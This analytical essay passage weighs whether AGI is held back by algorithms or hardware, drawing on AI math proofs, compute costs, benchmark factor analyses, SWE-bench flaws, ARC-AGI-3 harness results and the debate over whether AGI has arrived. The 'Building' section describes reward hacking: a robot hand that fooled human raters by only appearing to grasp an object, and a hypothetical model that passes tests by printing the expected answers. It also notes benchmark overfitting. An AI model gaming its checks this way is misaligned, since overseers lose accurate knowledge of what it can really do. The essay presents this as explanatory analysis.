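| A later model, with which "groundbreaking results" in math began | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki argues that this one number largely explains what each generation of models could do, and he wants companies to agree on limits based on it. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that in the accompanying chart the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, the total score on the ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues rose from 27 for GPT-4 to 57 for GPT-5. If the chart is right, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Pachocki concedes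 that reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering the loss.

The chart may be wrong. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden real progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

From GPT-5.3 on, the loss fell steeply. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to AI systems that helped with the work. It doesn't say how much came from research and how much from compute, which is where the two claims differ.

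Models got much better at mathematics as loss fell, but Mowshowitz notes that many other things improved at the same time. A lower loss also may not make a model more useful. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a far lower loss than GPT-5.2, and Mowshowitz's impression, as one user, was that it is more intelligent than earlier models but in many ways less useful. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a more basic objection from researchers at Google DeepMind, that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate.

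### Puzzles and proofs

Whatever the mix of compute and methods was, it worked on problems that people had chosen for their difficulty. In May 2025, the best language models scored about 3.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the later set of Chollet's grid puzzles. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0 percent. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would have grown less than ninefold in those sixteen months, so an explanation based on compute alone would have to account for such a large gain from that increase.

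FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. By September 2026, after Epoch AI had corrected errors in the set, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, meaning it had become so easy that it could no longer distinguish the best models.

Unlike those problems, the mathematics problems of autumn 2026 had no known answers. On September 8, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an unreleased model had settled a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. The question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The model proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The prize rules list four statements, any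 of which would resolve the problem, and the proof establishes the two that allow such a force.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents, or copies of the model, working at once. In 88 hours, they produced about 130 billion tokens, nearly half as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

OpenAI's staff also steered the agents. They chose the problem and gave different versions of it to different groups of agents. When about 100 agents solved a related problem, in which the fluid has no viscosity, the staff moved other agents to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. Later, the staff used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

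On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account, in which he says he had the idea of combining two approaches that had worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the right version of the problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

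The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and was far too long for a person to read. The next day, the organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library announced that the proof was correct. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian account of the checks, reports that several independent programs accepted the proof and that all 175,187 parts compiled without error, though some additional checks were still running on November 22. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute offering the million-dollar prize had not decided whether to award it, and that no human yet fully understood the argument. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines.

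Few people expected this. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had said 35 days earlier that proving the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, and guessed that a proof would come in 2050. In August, Claude had tried the problem and failed, though Anthropic reported that the attempt yielded a new result about the same function. Byrnes had thought a proof might turn out to be elegant, but the first verified one was not simple, and producing it did not take a new kind of machine.

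These results show that systems developed from language models can do original work at the highest level in at least one field, but not how far that ability extends, because Roitblat's point about proof checkers applies to them too. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

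### What the skeptics would have to explain

In 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society of AI researchers, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Skeptics have cited this as proof that experts reject the claim that general AI is easy once hardware improves, while optimists have said it proves academics underestimate AI.

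Much depends on what the respondents understood by "current approaches". If they meant larger models trained to predict text, the record from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 supports them, because most of the improvement came from something else. If they included training by reward on checkable problems, which OpenAI was already using by late 2024, they would need to explain why that approach could go from 3 to 95 percent on puzzles meant to resist memorization, and then on to open problems in mathematics, but would stop before AGI. They could answer that most work has no proof checker and that models still don't learn a job as they do it. That is a reasonable answer, but anyone who thought in 2025 that these systems could only recombine what people had written would still have to revise that view.

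Yann LeCun has not changed his mind. He said in September 2026, according to the French outlet Alliancy, that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, and he supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in

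5.8 × 10⁷ s × 2 × 10⁶ bytes/s ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes,

which is comparable to all the text used to train a large language model.

Most of those bytes repeat what the child saw a moment before. People who are born blind receive none of them and still learn to reason, work and find their way around. The calculation gives some reason to think that robots will need more than text, but less reason to think that a machine can't do intellectual work without sight. LeCun's argument should matter least in mathematics, so the proofs of 2026 are a weak test of it.

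Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is a more surprising skeptic because he did as much as anyone to popularize scaling. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, this time with bigger computers. He didn't believe that scaling up a hundredfold would transform everything, mainly because models generalize much worse than people. He compared models to a student who has practiced competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and people to one who practiced for 100 hours, did nearly as well, and will probably have the better career.

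What happened in 2026 is compatible with much of this. OpenAI credits its faster progress to research as well as compute. But that research improved language models rather than replacing them, so if Sutskever was right that the field needed new ideas, some of those ideas were apparently incremental. This counts against the strict algorithm claim, that one method is missing. It is also still unclear whether the generalization problem is solved, because a model that proves theorems after reading most of the world's mathematics may still need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

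Sutton objected that language models don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. Developers added this kind of learning through post-training with rewards, and it seems to have brought much of the progress he doubted. In that sense, he was right that models needed it. But this learning normally ends before the model goes into use, and Sutton wants an agent that keeps learning from whatever happens to it, as an animal does.

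### Whether anything this expensive is easy

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, a large part of it on data centers. The Apollo program cost about $260 billion in 2020 dollars over more than a decade. The four companies' planned spending would cover nearly 1,500 training runs like Grok 4's, although much of the equipment will serve customers instead of training new models.

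If "easy" means cheap, this settles the matter for the first AGI. If it means that no further discovery is necessary, the cost is beside the point, but only as long as somebody can keep paying it. Genewein and colleagues break down the growth in compute over the last decade into about 1.5-fold a year from better hardware and 2.5-fold from bigger budgets. Most of the growth therefore came from spending and not from the progress in chips on which the hardware claim originally relied. If the four companies increased their capital spending 2.5-fold every year, it would go from $725 billion in 2026 to

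725 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 11,300 billion dollars in 2029,

which is about a third of the US economy. Spending on the largest training runs could grow faster than total capital spending for a while, since each run takes only a small part of the total, but not indefinitely.

AI progress slows but doesn't stop once budgets stop growing. Assuming algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute has grown about 11-fold a year (1.5 from hardware × 2.5 from budgets × 3 from algorithms = 11.25). Without budget growth, it would grow 4.5-fold a year. People who expect AGI within a few years often assume the higher rate, and those who expect a long wait have good reason to ask how long it can last.

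Repeating an achievement costs much less than achieving it the first time. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the compute cost of running a given AI workload will fall fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* relays an estimate that OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes took $15 million. Six years later, the same work would cost about $3,700.

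AI can already produce some good mathematics cheaply. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results on long-standing open problems and puts the cost of the tokens needed to find all the solutions at roughly $2,000. That figure excludes the cost of developing the model and the time of the people who chose the problems and checked the answers. AGI could be easy in the same limited sense, cheap to use once someone has spent an enormous amount of money building it for the first time.

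### Results that would favor each side

The cleanest test of the hardware claim would be to keep the methods fixed and add only compute. If a model trained with 2026 methods and a hundred times the compute could join a company and learn an unfamiliar job over several months, the claim would be strongly supported. If the model wrote better proofs but still forgot within days what a colleague had explained, more compute would not have been enough. Nobody is likely to run exactly this test, because no developer would spend that much money without using its latest ideas.

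Pachocki's forecast is almost testable. He expects transformative new abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. But he says he doesn't know what they will be, so almost any impressive new ability would count as a success. The forecast would be much more informative if OpenAI named some tasks in advance, preferably outside mathematics and programming, and said what would count as failure.

The opposite test would be cheaper. A developer could train a model with today's best methods but only as much compute as GPT-3 used, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, for perhaps $200,000. For a fair comparison, the training data would have to exclude anything written by larger models. If the model came close to the best models of 2026, algorithms would account for most of the progress since 2020, and Byrnes's hope for a small and powerful learner would look less far-fetched. Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests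 that the model would fall well short of them.

Any estimate of past progress would be much weaker evidence for the algorithm claim than one demonstration of a new method that does what large models can't, such as learning a trade from a few weeks of practice, on hardware a university could afford. Each year that thousands of well-funded researchers fail to produce one makes it a little less likely that the missing method is simple.

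AGI could arrive in a way that doesn't settle whether algorithms or hardware had held it back. OpenAI reports that AI systems have already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, and Pachocki thinks they could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. Suppose that 10,000 agents, running for a week in a data center worth billions of dollars, find a learning method that fits on one page and leads to AGI. Byrnes could say that one simple algorithm had been missing all along, and Moravec could reply that finding it required enough computing power.

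## What test scores measure in a machine

Most of the evidence that AI has improved so fast consists of test scores, so it matters what they measure. The psychologist Edwin Boring would not call a rat's maze an intelligence test until somebody had shown that rats that did well in it also tended to do well on other tests. Researchers have since run that check on language models, treating each model like a person taking a set of tests.

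### A common factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with the scores of 3,862 models on a public website and kept only 591, because many were near copies of one another. The twelve tests covered reasoning, specialized knowledge, reading and mathematics. Every pair of tests had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. One general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance, while in people it usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent.

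Part of the difference comes from the tests. Some had thousands of questions, which would exhaust a person, and long tests give steadier scores. But the average correlation among the six shortest tests was still 0.63. The tests were also unusually alike, since all consisted of text and none measured spatial ability or short-term memory.

Other researchers have used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of all the scores that best captures the differences between models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied it to models that had only been pretrained. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of tasks, including video games and computer use. Two studies appeared in 2026, Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* and *A Neuropsychologically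 Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, which uses factor analysis.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance due to the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | a broad set from 2023 on | about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
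| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the methods and models differ. Still, the smallest set of benchmarks gave the strongest factor, and the most varied set gave the weakest. Some of the factor's apparent strength may come from giving models several very similar tests.

The *ADELE technical blog* points out that Ryan Burnell and others found three factors in 2023 rather than one: reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. This conflicts less with the single-factor result than it seems to. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modeling, so a general factor could sit above all three, as it does in psychologists' theories of human ability.

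### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI uses this agreement between benchmarks to give each model one overall score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose estimate of algorithmic progress relied on the same ratings. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)).

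- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model with C equal to D scores 50 percent.
- α says how sharply scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty.

Their estimates of C were 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with D = 2 and α = 4, GPT-4 should score 1 / (1 + e^1.6), or about 17 percent, and GPT-5 should score 1 / (1 + e^−2.6), or about 93 percent.

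Nobody knows C, D or α beforehand, so a program finds them all together:

1. Collect known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible combinations.
2. Set every C and D to 0 and every α to 1.
3. Compare the formula's predictions with the known scores, and adjust the numbers to shrink the squared errors.
4. Hold one benchmark fixed as a reference point. Otherwise, adding 5 to every C and every D would leave all the predictions unchanged, and the scale would have no zero.

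Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models link their tests. Epoch AI sets the scale of its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences on this scale are meaningful, so a score of 75 would not mean that a model is half as capable as GPT-5.

The formula assumes that one number can describe a model, so the existence of an index is not evidence that models have a single ability. The test is how well its predictions match actual scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 known scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 71 percent of the variation. That is a good fit, but those same scores had helped set the ratings. The errors also followed a pattern, with Anthropic's Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

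The choice of benchmarks also affects Epoch AI's number. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even though no model had changed. Van der Maas and colleagues defended intelligence scores as an index like the Dow Jones average, and that description fits Epoch AI's number very well. The description leaves open whether the number corresponds to anything inside the models.

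### A common factor or a common budget

Among children of mixed ages, vocabulary correlates with shoe size, because older children know more words and have bigger feet. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing children of the same age. Most studies of AI models, however, group old and new models together.

This can produce a strong common factor from nothing. Suppose two benchmarks test unrelated abilities. In 2023, the average model scores 20 on both, and in 2026 the average model scores 80 on both, because developers have worked on each ability separately. Within each year, scores have a standard deviation of 5 and no correlation. In a sample with equal numbers from both years, the gap between the years contributes a variance of 30² = 900 and the differences within a year contribute 5² = 25. The correlation between the two benchmarks is then

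900 / (900 + 25) = 0.97.

Krakauer tested how much of the real factor comes from release dates. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below it. The main component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. So release dates alone don't explain the factor, although 19 models are very few for such an analysis.

Date is only a rough guide to investment, however, because a rich company and a university may release models in the same week. The models in Ilić and Gignac's sample ranged from roughly 100 million parameters to 238 billion, a factor of more than 2,000, and human brains differ by far less. With the two largest models left out, parameter count had a correlation of 0.54 with the general factor, so it accounts for about 29 percent (0.54²) of the differences between models on that factor. The rest could reflect better data, longer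 training or better methods. None of these studies controls for compute, data and date all at once.

Ruan and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of compute. They compared models within families, meaning sets of models that one developer built in much the same way at different sizes. Within each family, every tenfold increase in training compute raised the main component by about the same amount.

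If one input raises scores in reading, arithmetic and programming together, without separate work on each, the models may have one ability that serves all three. Another possible explanation is that the training text contains all three subjects, so a model that gets more out of the text learns more of each. Similarly, a longer school day could improve results in both French and chemistry even if the two subjects don't draw on a single talent.

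Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, "deep" and "contingent", in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the deep world, developers can only raise one underlying ability, and everything improves with it. In the contingent world, they have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want them all. Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in the second-largest component of its data. Models that score high on this component are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague who saw only how the component weighted the benchmarks said it was Claude, and the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect.

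The component was only borderline significant, and the Claude models date from 2024 and 2025. Still, whether general ability is deep or contingent matters a great deal for the claim that better hardware would make general AI easy. If it is deep, more compute should also improve abilities that nobody tests or trains, but if it is contingent, somebody has to pay to train a machine for each new job.

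Krakauer believes that models are growing more specialized beneath the common factor, but one of his arguments is weaker than it looks. After he removed the main component from five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, and the average of all 10 was −0.24. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weight in that component, so removing it forces each model's five leftover scores to add up to nearly zero. If those leftovers are equally variable, their average correlation must be about −1/4, even if the models have no tendency to specialize. His finding that pairs of similar tests stayed positively correlated is better evidence, because the arithmetic doesn't require it.

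### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A benchmark's results can agree with those of other benchmarks even when its name is misleading. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or misleading. The review includes a checklist for benchmark designers.

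A test should correlate more strongly with other tests of the same ability than with tests of something else. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene, clearly failed this check in Ilić and Gignac's data. They had classed it as a reasoning test, but its scores correlated at 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests and at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which they had classed as reading. So HellaSwag didn't mainly measure what the other two reasoning tests measured in those models.

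Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between models' scores on benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between scores on benchmarks in different categories. A model's score on one mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its score on another only a little better than a coding score would. Epoch AI warns that such correlations run high when a sample includes models released years apart, which may hide larger differences between categories.

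Faulty questions and leaked answers are simpler problems, but they can spoil a benchmark just as thoroughly. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 real problems from 12 public software projects, and automatic tests check each fix. Developers used the benchmark to advertise their models for well over a year. Then the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI investigated why. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) recommends that people stop using the benchmark.

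OpenAI examined the 27.6 percent of problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4 percent of those had faulty tests that rejected repairs that worked. Together that comes to

0.276 × 0.594 = 0.164,

or about one problem in six across the whole set. A programmer who repaired everything correctly could therefore score as little as 84 percent, so the last few points before the ceiling may have said very little about programming. OpenAI also found that models had met some of the problems and solutions in training. The two faults push scores in opposite directions, and nobody can say from the score alone which had more effect on a given model. The audit also concentrated on failures, so it is a poor guide to how many wrong repairs the tests accept.

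OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Replacing a leaked test helps for a while, but the replacement will start to leak as soon as people discuss its tasks online.

### IQ tests for machines

A language model's score on a human intelligence test can also be inflated if the model saw the questions in training. The journalist Maxim Lott gives these tests to language models on his website, Tracking AI. In spring 2025, OpenAI's model o3 scored about 136 on a test that Mensa Norway publishes online, and about 116 on one that Lott had kept off the internet. Among people, 136 is in the top 1 percent and 116 is in the top 15 percent. Earlier exposure to the public puzzles may explain the gap, or the private ones may have been harder.

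Even a score on a secret test doesn't mean the same for a machine. An examiner converts the number of right answers into a rank among people of the same age, then into a score on the scale where 100 is average. The rank itself carries over: a machine with 130 got more answers right than about 98 percent of people would. What doesn't carry over is the reason anyone cares. If vocabulary and arithmetic have a correlation of 0.56 among people, a person with 130 on vocabulary will average

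100 + 0.56 × 30 ≈ 117

on arithmetic. Employers and schools use intelligence tests because of predictions like this. By Boring's rule, nobody can make such a prediction for a machine until somebody has measured the correlation in machines. Even then, it might hold only for models built in the way that the tested ones were.

Ilić and Gignac describe a stricter test, which the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed after IBM's program Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Experts on human intelligence would write a new battery of tests just for the computer. At the first level, its engineers could add data and algorithms to prepare it. At the second, it would have to use what it already had. Ilić and Gignac think modern models have partly met the second condition, since developers aren't supposed to train them on the benchmarks. But they leave open whether their factor reflects achievement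 (what a model has learned) or intelligence (how well it handles something new).

### One model, two scores

Chollet designed his puzzles to measure learning instead of achievement. The latest set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people needed, so trying everything at random earns little. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public to set the human standard.

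In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI found this hard to believe, because the same model had finished a Pokémon game and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, the software that connected the model to the games. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

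OpenAI changed both settings. Its harness kept the model's reasoning and, when the record grew too long, summarized it instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses and published the results on the same day. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory system, which kept Astra's hidden reasoning between moves.

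| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same trained model, Astra, scored at best 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in the other on the same games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did far better with no reasoning in one harness than with maximum reasoning in the other. TNW also admits that it had repeated a misleading comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7, which is still a very large improvement.

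Comparing what each procedure allowed makes more sense than concluding, as a strict operationalist would have to, that Astra has two different intelligences because the procedures differ. The Standard harness tests whether a model can both learn a game and write notes containing everything it will need later. People who took the test did not have to do this, since they could remember what they had just been thinking. In this respect, the Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, and it is closer to what customers use, though the Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies.

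So the 37-point gap between the scores is mostly due to memory. Anyone who counts managing one's own memory as part of intelligence has a reason to prefer the lower score. ARC Prize leans that way, and says a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. But nobody could have tested Astra without any harness, because a model needs some software to receive the game and send its moves.

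The high score is some evidence of learning. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It calls the result a major advance but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. A person can learn one of these games in minutes but needs months to learn a job.

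### From scores to work

Scores predict other scores quite well. Ruan and colleagues forecast how GPT-4 would do at multi-step tasks using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. Ho and colleagues compared their model ratings with time horizons published by METR, which tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model can finish about half the time. The ratings accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But somebody prepared all these tasks in advance, with a definite way to mark them.

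In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, and researchers may be hard on a rival answer to their own question. The gap between engineering and judgment is still informative, because coding benchmarks measure engineering, which the agents did well.

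Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) studied what happened to software when programmers used AI. Coding activity rose by as much as 180 percent. Releases of software rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. A critic of benchmarks might conclude that the coding scores were hollow, but the numbers don't require that. Suppose that writing code is 36 percent of the work behind a release, that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. The time per release becomes

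0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, so programmers can release about 1 / 0.77 = 1.3 times as much. A coding score can be an accurate measure of coding and a poor forecast of output, because someone still has to decide what to build, check it and find people who want it. Whether machines could do those parts as well is exactly what a coding score leaves out. The same figures would also appear if much of the extra code were bad.

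### What would show a single ability

Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that no developer has trained for, and seeing whether the scores follow the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what developers trained on. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also get more attention than others, so the published ones are a biased sample.

An experiment would be more convincing than another correlation. A developer could give three copies of one model the same amount of extra training, one in mathematics, one in programming and one in law. Examiners who had no part in the training would then choose new tasks from outside all three fields, such as running a small shop or learning an invented card game. A fourth copy would get no extra training, for comparison. The trained copies would have almost the same compute and date, so neither could create a common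 factor.

If every trained copy improved on the new tasks by a similar amount, whatever it had studied, that would be strong evidence for a single ability that transfers. If each copy improved only in its own field, the common factor in today's scores would seem more likely to reflect what developers had paid for. A mixed result seems most likely, with training in mathematics helping with the card game but not with the shop.

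## Who needs a definition: builders, judges and people who warn of danger

AI companies built the models of 2026 without waiting for an experiment like that or for an agreed definition of intelligence. This answers the definition objection only for builders. People who judge whether a machine is AGI, and people who warn that it could be dangerous, use the word "intelligence" for other purposes, and some of them need a definition much more than others.

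### Building

The argument that builders need no definition starts with evolution, which produced people without any rule about intelligence. Similarly, people can train a model to predict text, or reward it for good answers, without mentioning intelligence. Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, admits in an article by Johnson that researchers built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

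Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast does, but they could judge the result by tasting it. Critics of the evolution argument can make a similar point about AI, that its builders need a way to judge what they have made. Somebody chooses the tasks and rewards, and training produces whatever earns the reward, which may not be intelligence. The example of evolution does little to answer this objection. Selection for offspring led to people in one lineage and to mosses and beetles in others, and none of these outcomes counts as a failure, whereas a company that wants AGI can spend billions and get something else.

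An experiment from 2017 supports both sides. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which are hard to describe in a formula. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A program learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the robot's reward. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do backflips, though nobody had defined one. But when the researchers used this method to teach a robot hand to grasp an object, it learned to move between the camera and the object, because the people watching rewarded it when it only seemed to be holding the object.

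Computer programs are easier to check than grasps, but they raise the same problem. Suppose a developer rewards a model for programs that pass ten tests. In 1,000 attempts, the model solves the problem 50 times and fails 850 times. In the other 100, it writes a program that just prints the ten answers the tests look for. Training strengthens whatever led to the 150 rewarded attempts, and two-thirds of those were cheating. If the developer hides the tests, so that only 10 attempts succeed by cheating, the honest share rises from 33 percent to

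50 / (50 + 10) = 83 percent.

To improve the reward, the developer has to be more exact about what counts as a working program, but doesn't have to define intelligence.

If machines mostly learn what somebody rewards in training, they should be best at work that is easy to check. That has held so far, with their most impressive results in mathematics and programming. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expected the same of OpenAI's newest model. But machines also learn some abilities that nobody specifically rewards. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, yet it could translate and do simple sums.

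Developers can also reward the wrong thing by treating a test as the goal. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus complain in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that companies increasingly prepare models for benchmarks or for material that closely resembles them. They cite medical tests in which models answered correctly even when key information was missing, but became unreliable after small changes to the questions.

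Builders therefore need a way to recognize success at each kind of work they care about, but not a definition of intelligence. A company that wants a machine to learn an unfamiliar job over several months has to find a way to reward such learning, or hope it comes as a by-product of something else.

### Judging whether AGI has arrived

In February 2026, the journal *Nature* published a comment by Bergen, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, and the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, concluded that it does. They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. Their argument, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes at length, goes roughly like this:

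1. People clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, although there is no exact line between the two.
2. We credit other people with it because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No single test decides the matter, but evidence accumulates.
3. We should judge machines in the same way.
4. Language models do well in many fields, often on stronger evidence than we ask of a person.
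5. So language models have general intelligence.

Johnson describes how the group sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The group thought that the best language models had already reached the first two tiers, and that almost no person could reach the third.

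The group acknowledges that some people think general intelligence doesn't exist, even in humans. It calls this view coherent but sets it aside as too far from most discussion of AI. The argument can therefore prove only that if people have general intelligence, language models do too. LeCun and the other critics who deny that people have it could accept that statement and still reject the claim that AGI has arrived.

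The step from people to machines is the weakest. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected under the Daily Nous post that knowing how someone produced an answer is also evidence. Suppose 90 percent of people with broad medical ability pass a difficult examination, and only 1 percent of people without it do. A pass is then 90 times as likely from a person who has the ability as from one who lacks it. Now suppose that a machine without broad ability would still pass half the time, because it has trained on thousands of similar questions. The ratio falls to

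0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8.

The same result is much weaker evidence in the machine's case, so it isn't prejudice to give it less weight. Chen and his co-authors can answer that they rely on many results. Ten independent results of this strength would multiply to 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. But the results aren't independent if the same training text helped with all of them.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that the comment depends on a weakened definition. In their account, AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and others later equated it with benchmark scores or the ability to do paid work. Their history is only partly right, because the earliest known definition, given by Gubrud in 1997, already included work. He described systems usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence.

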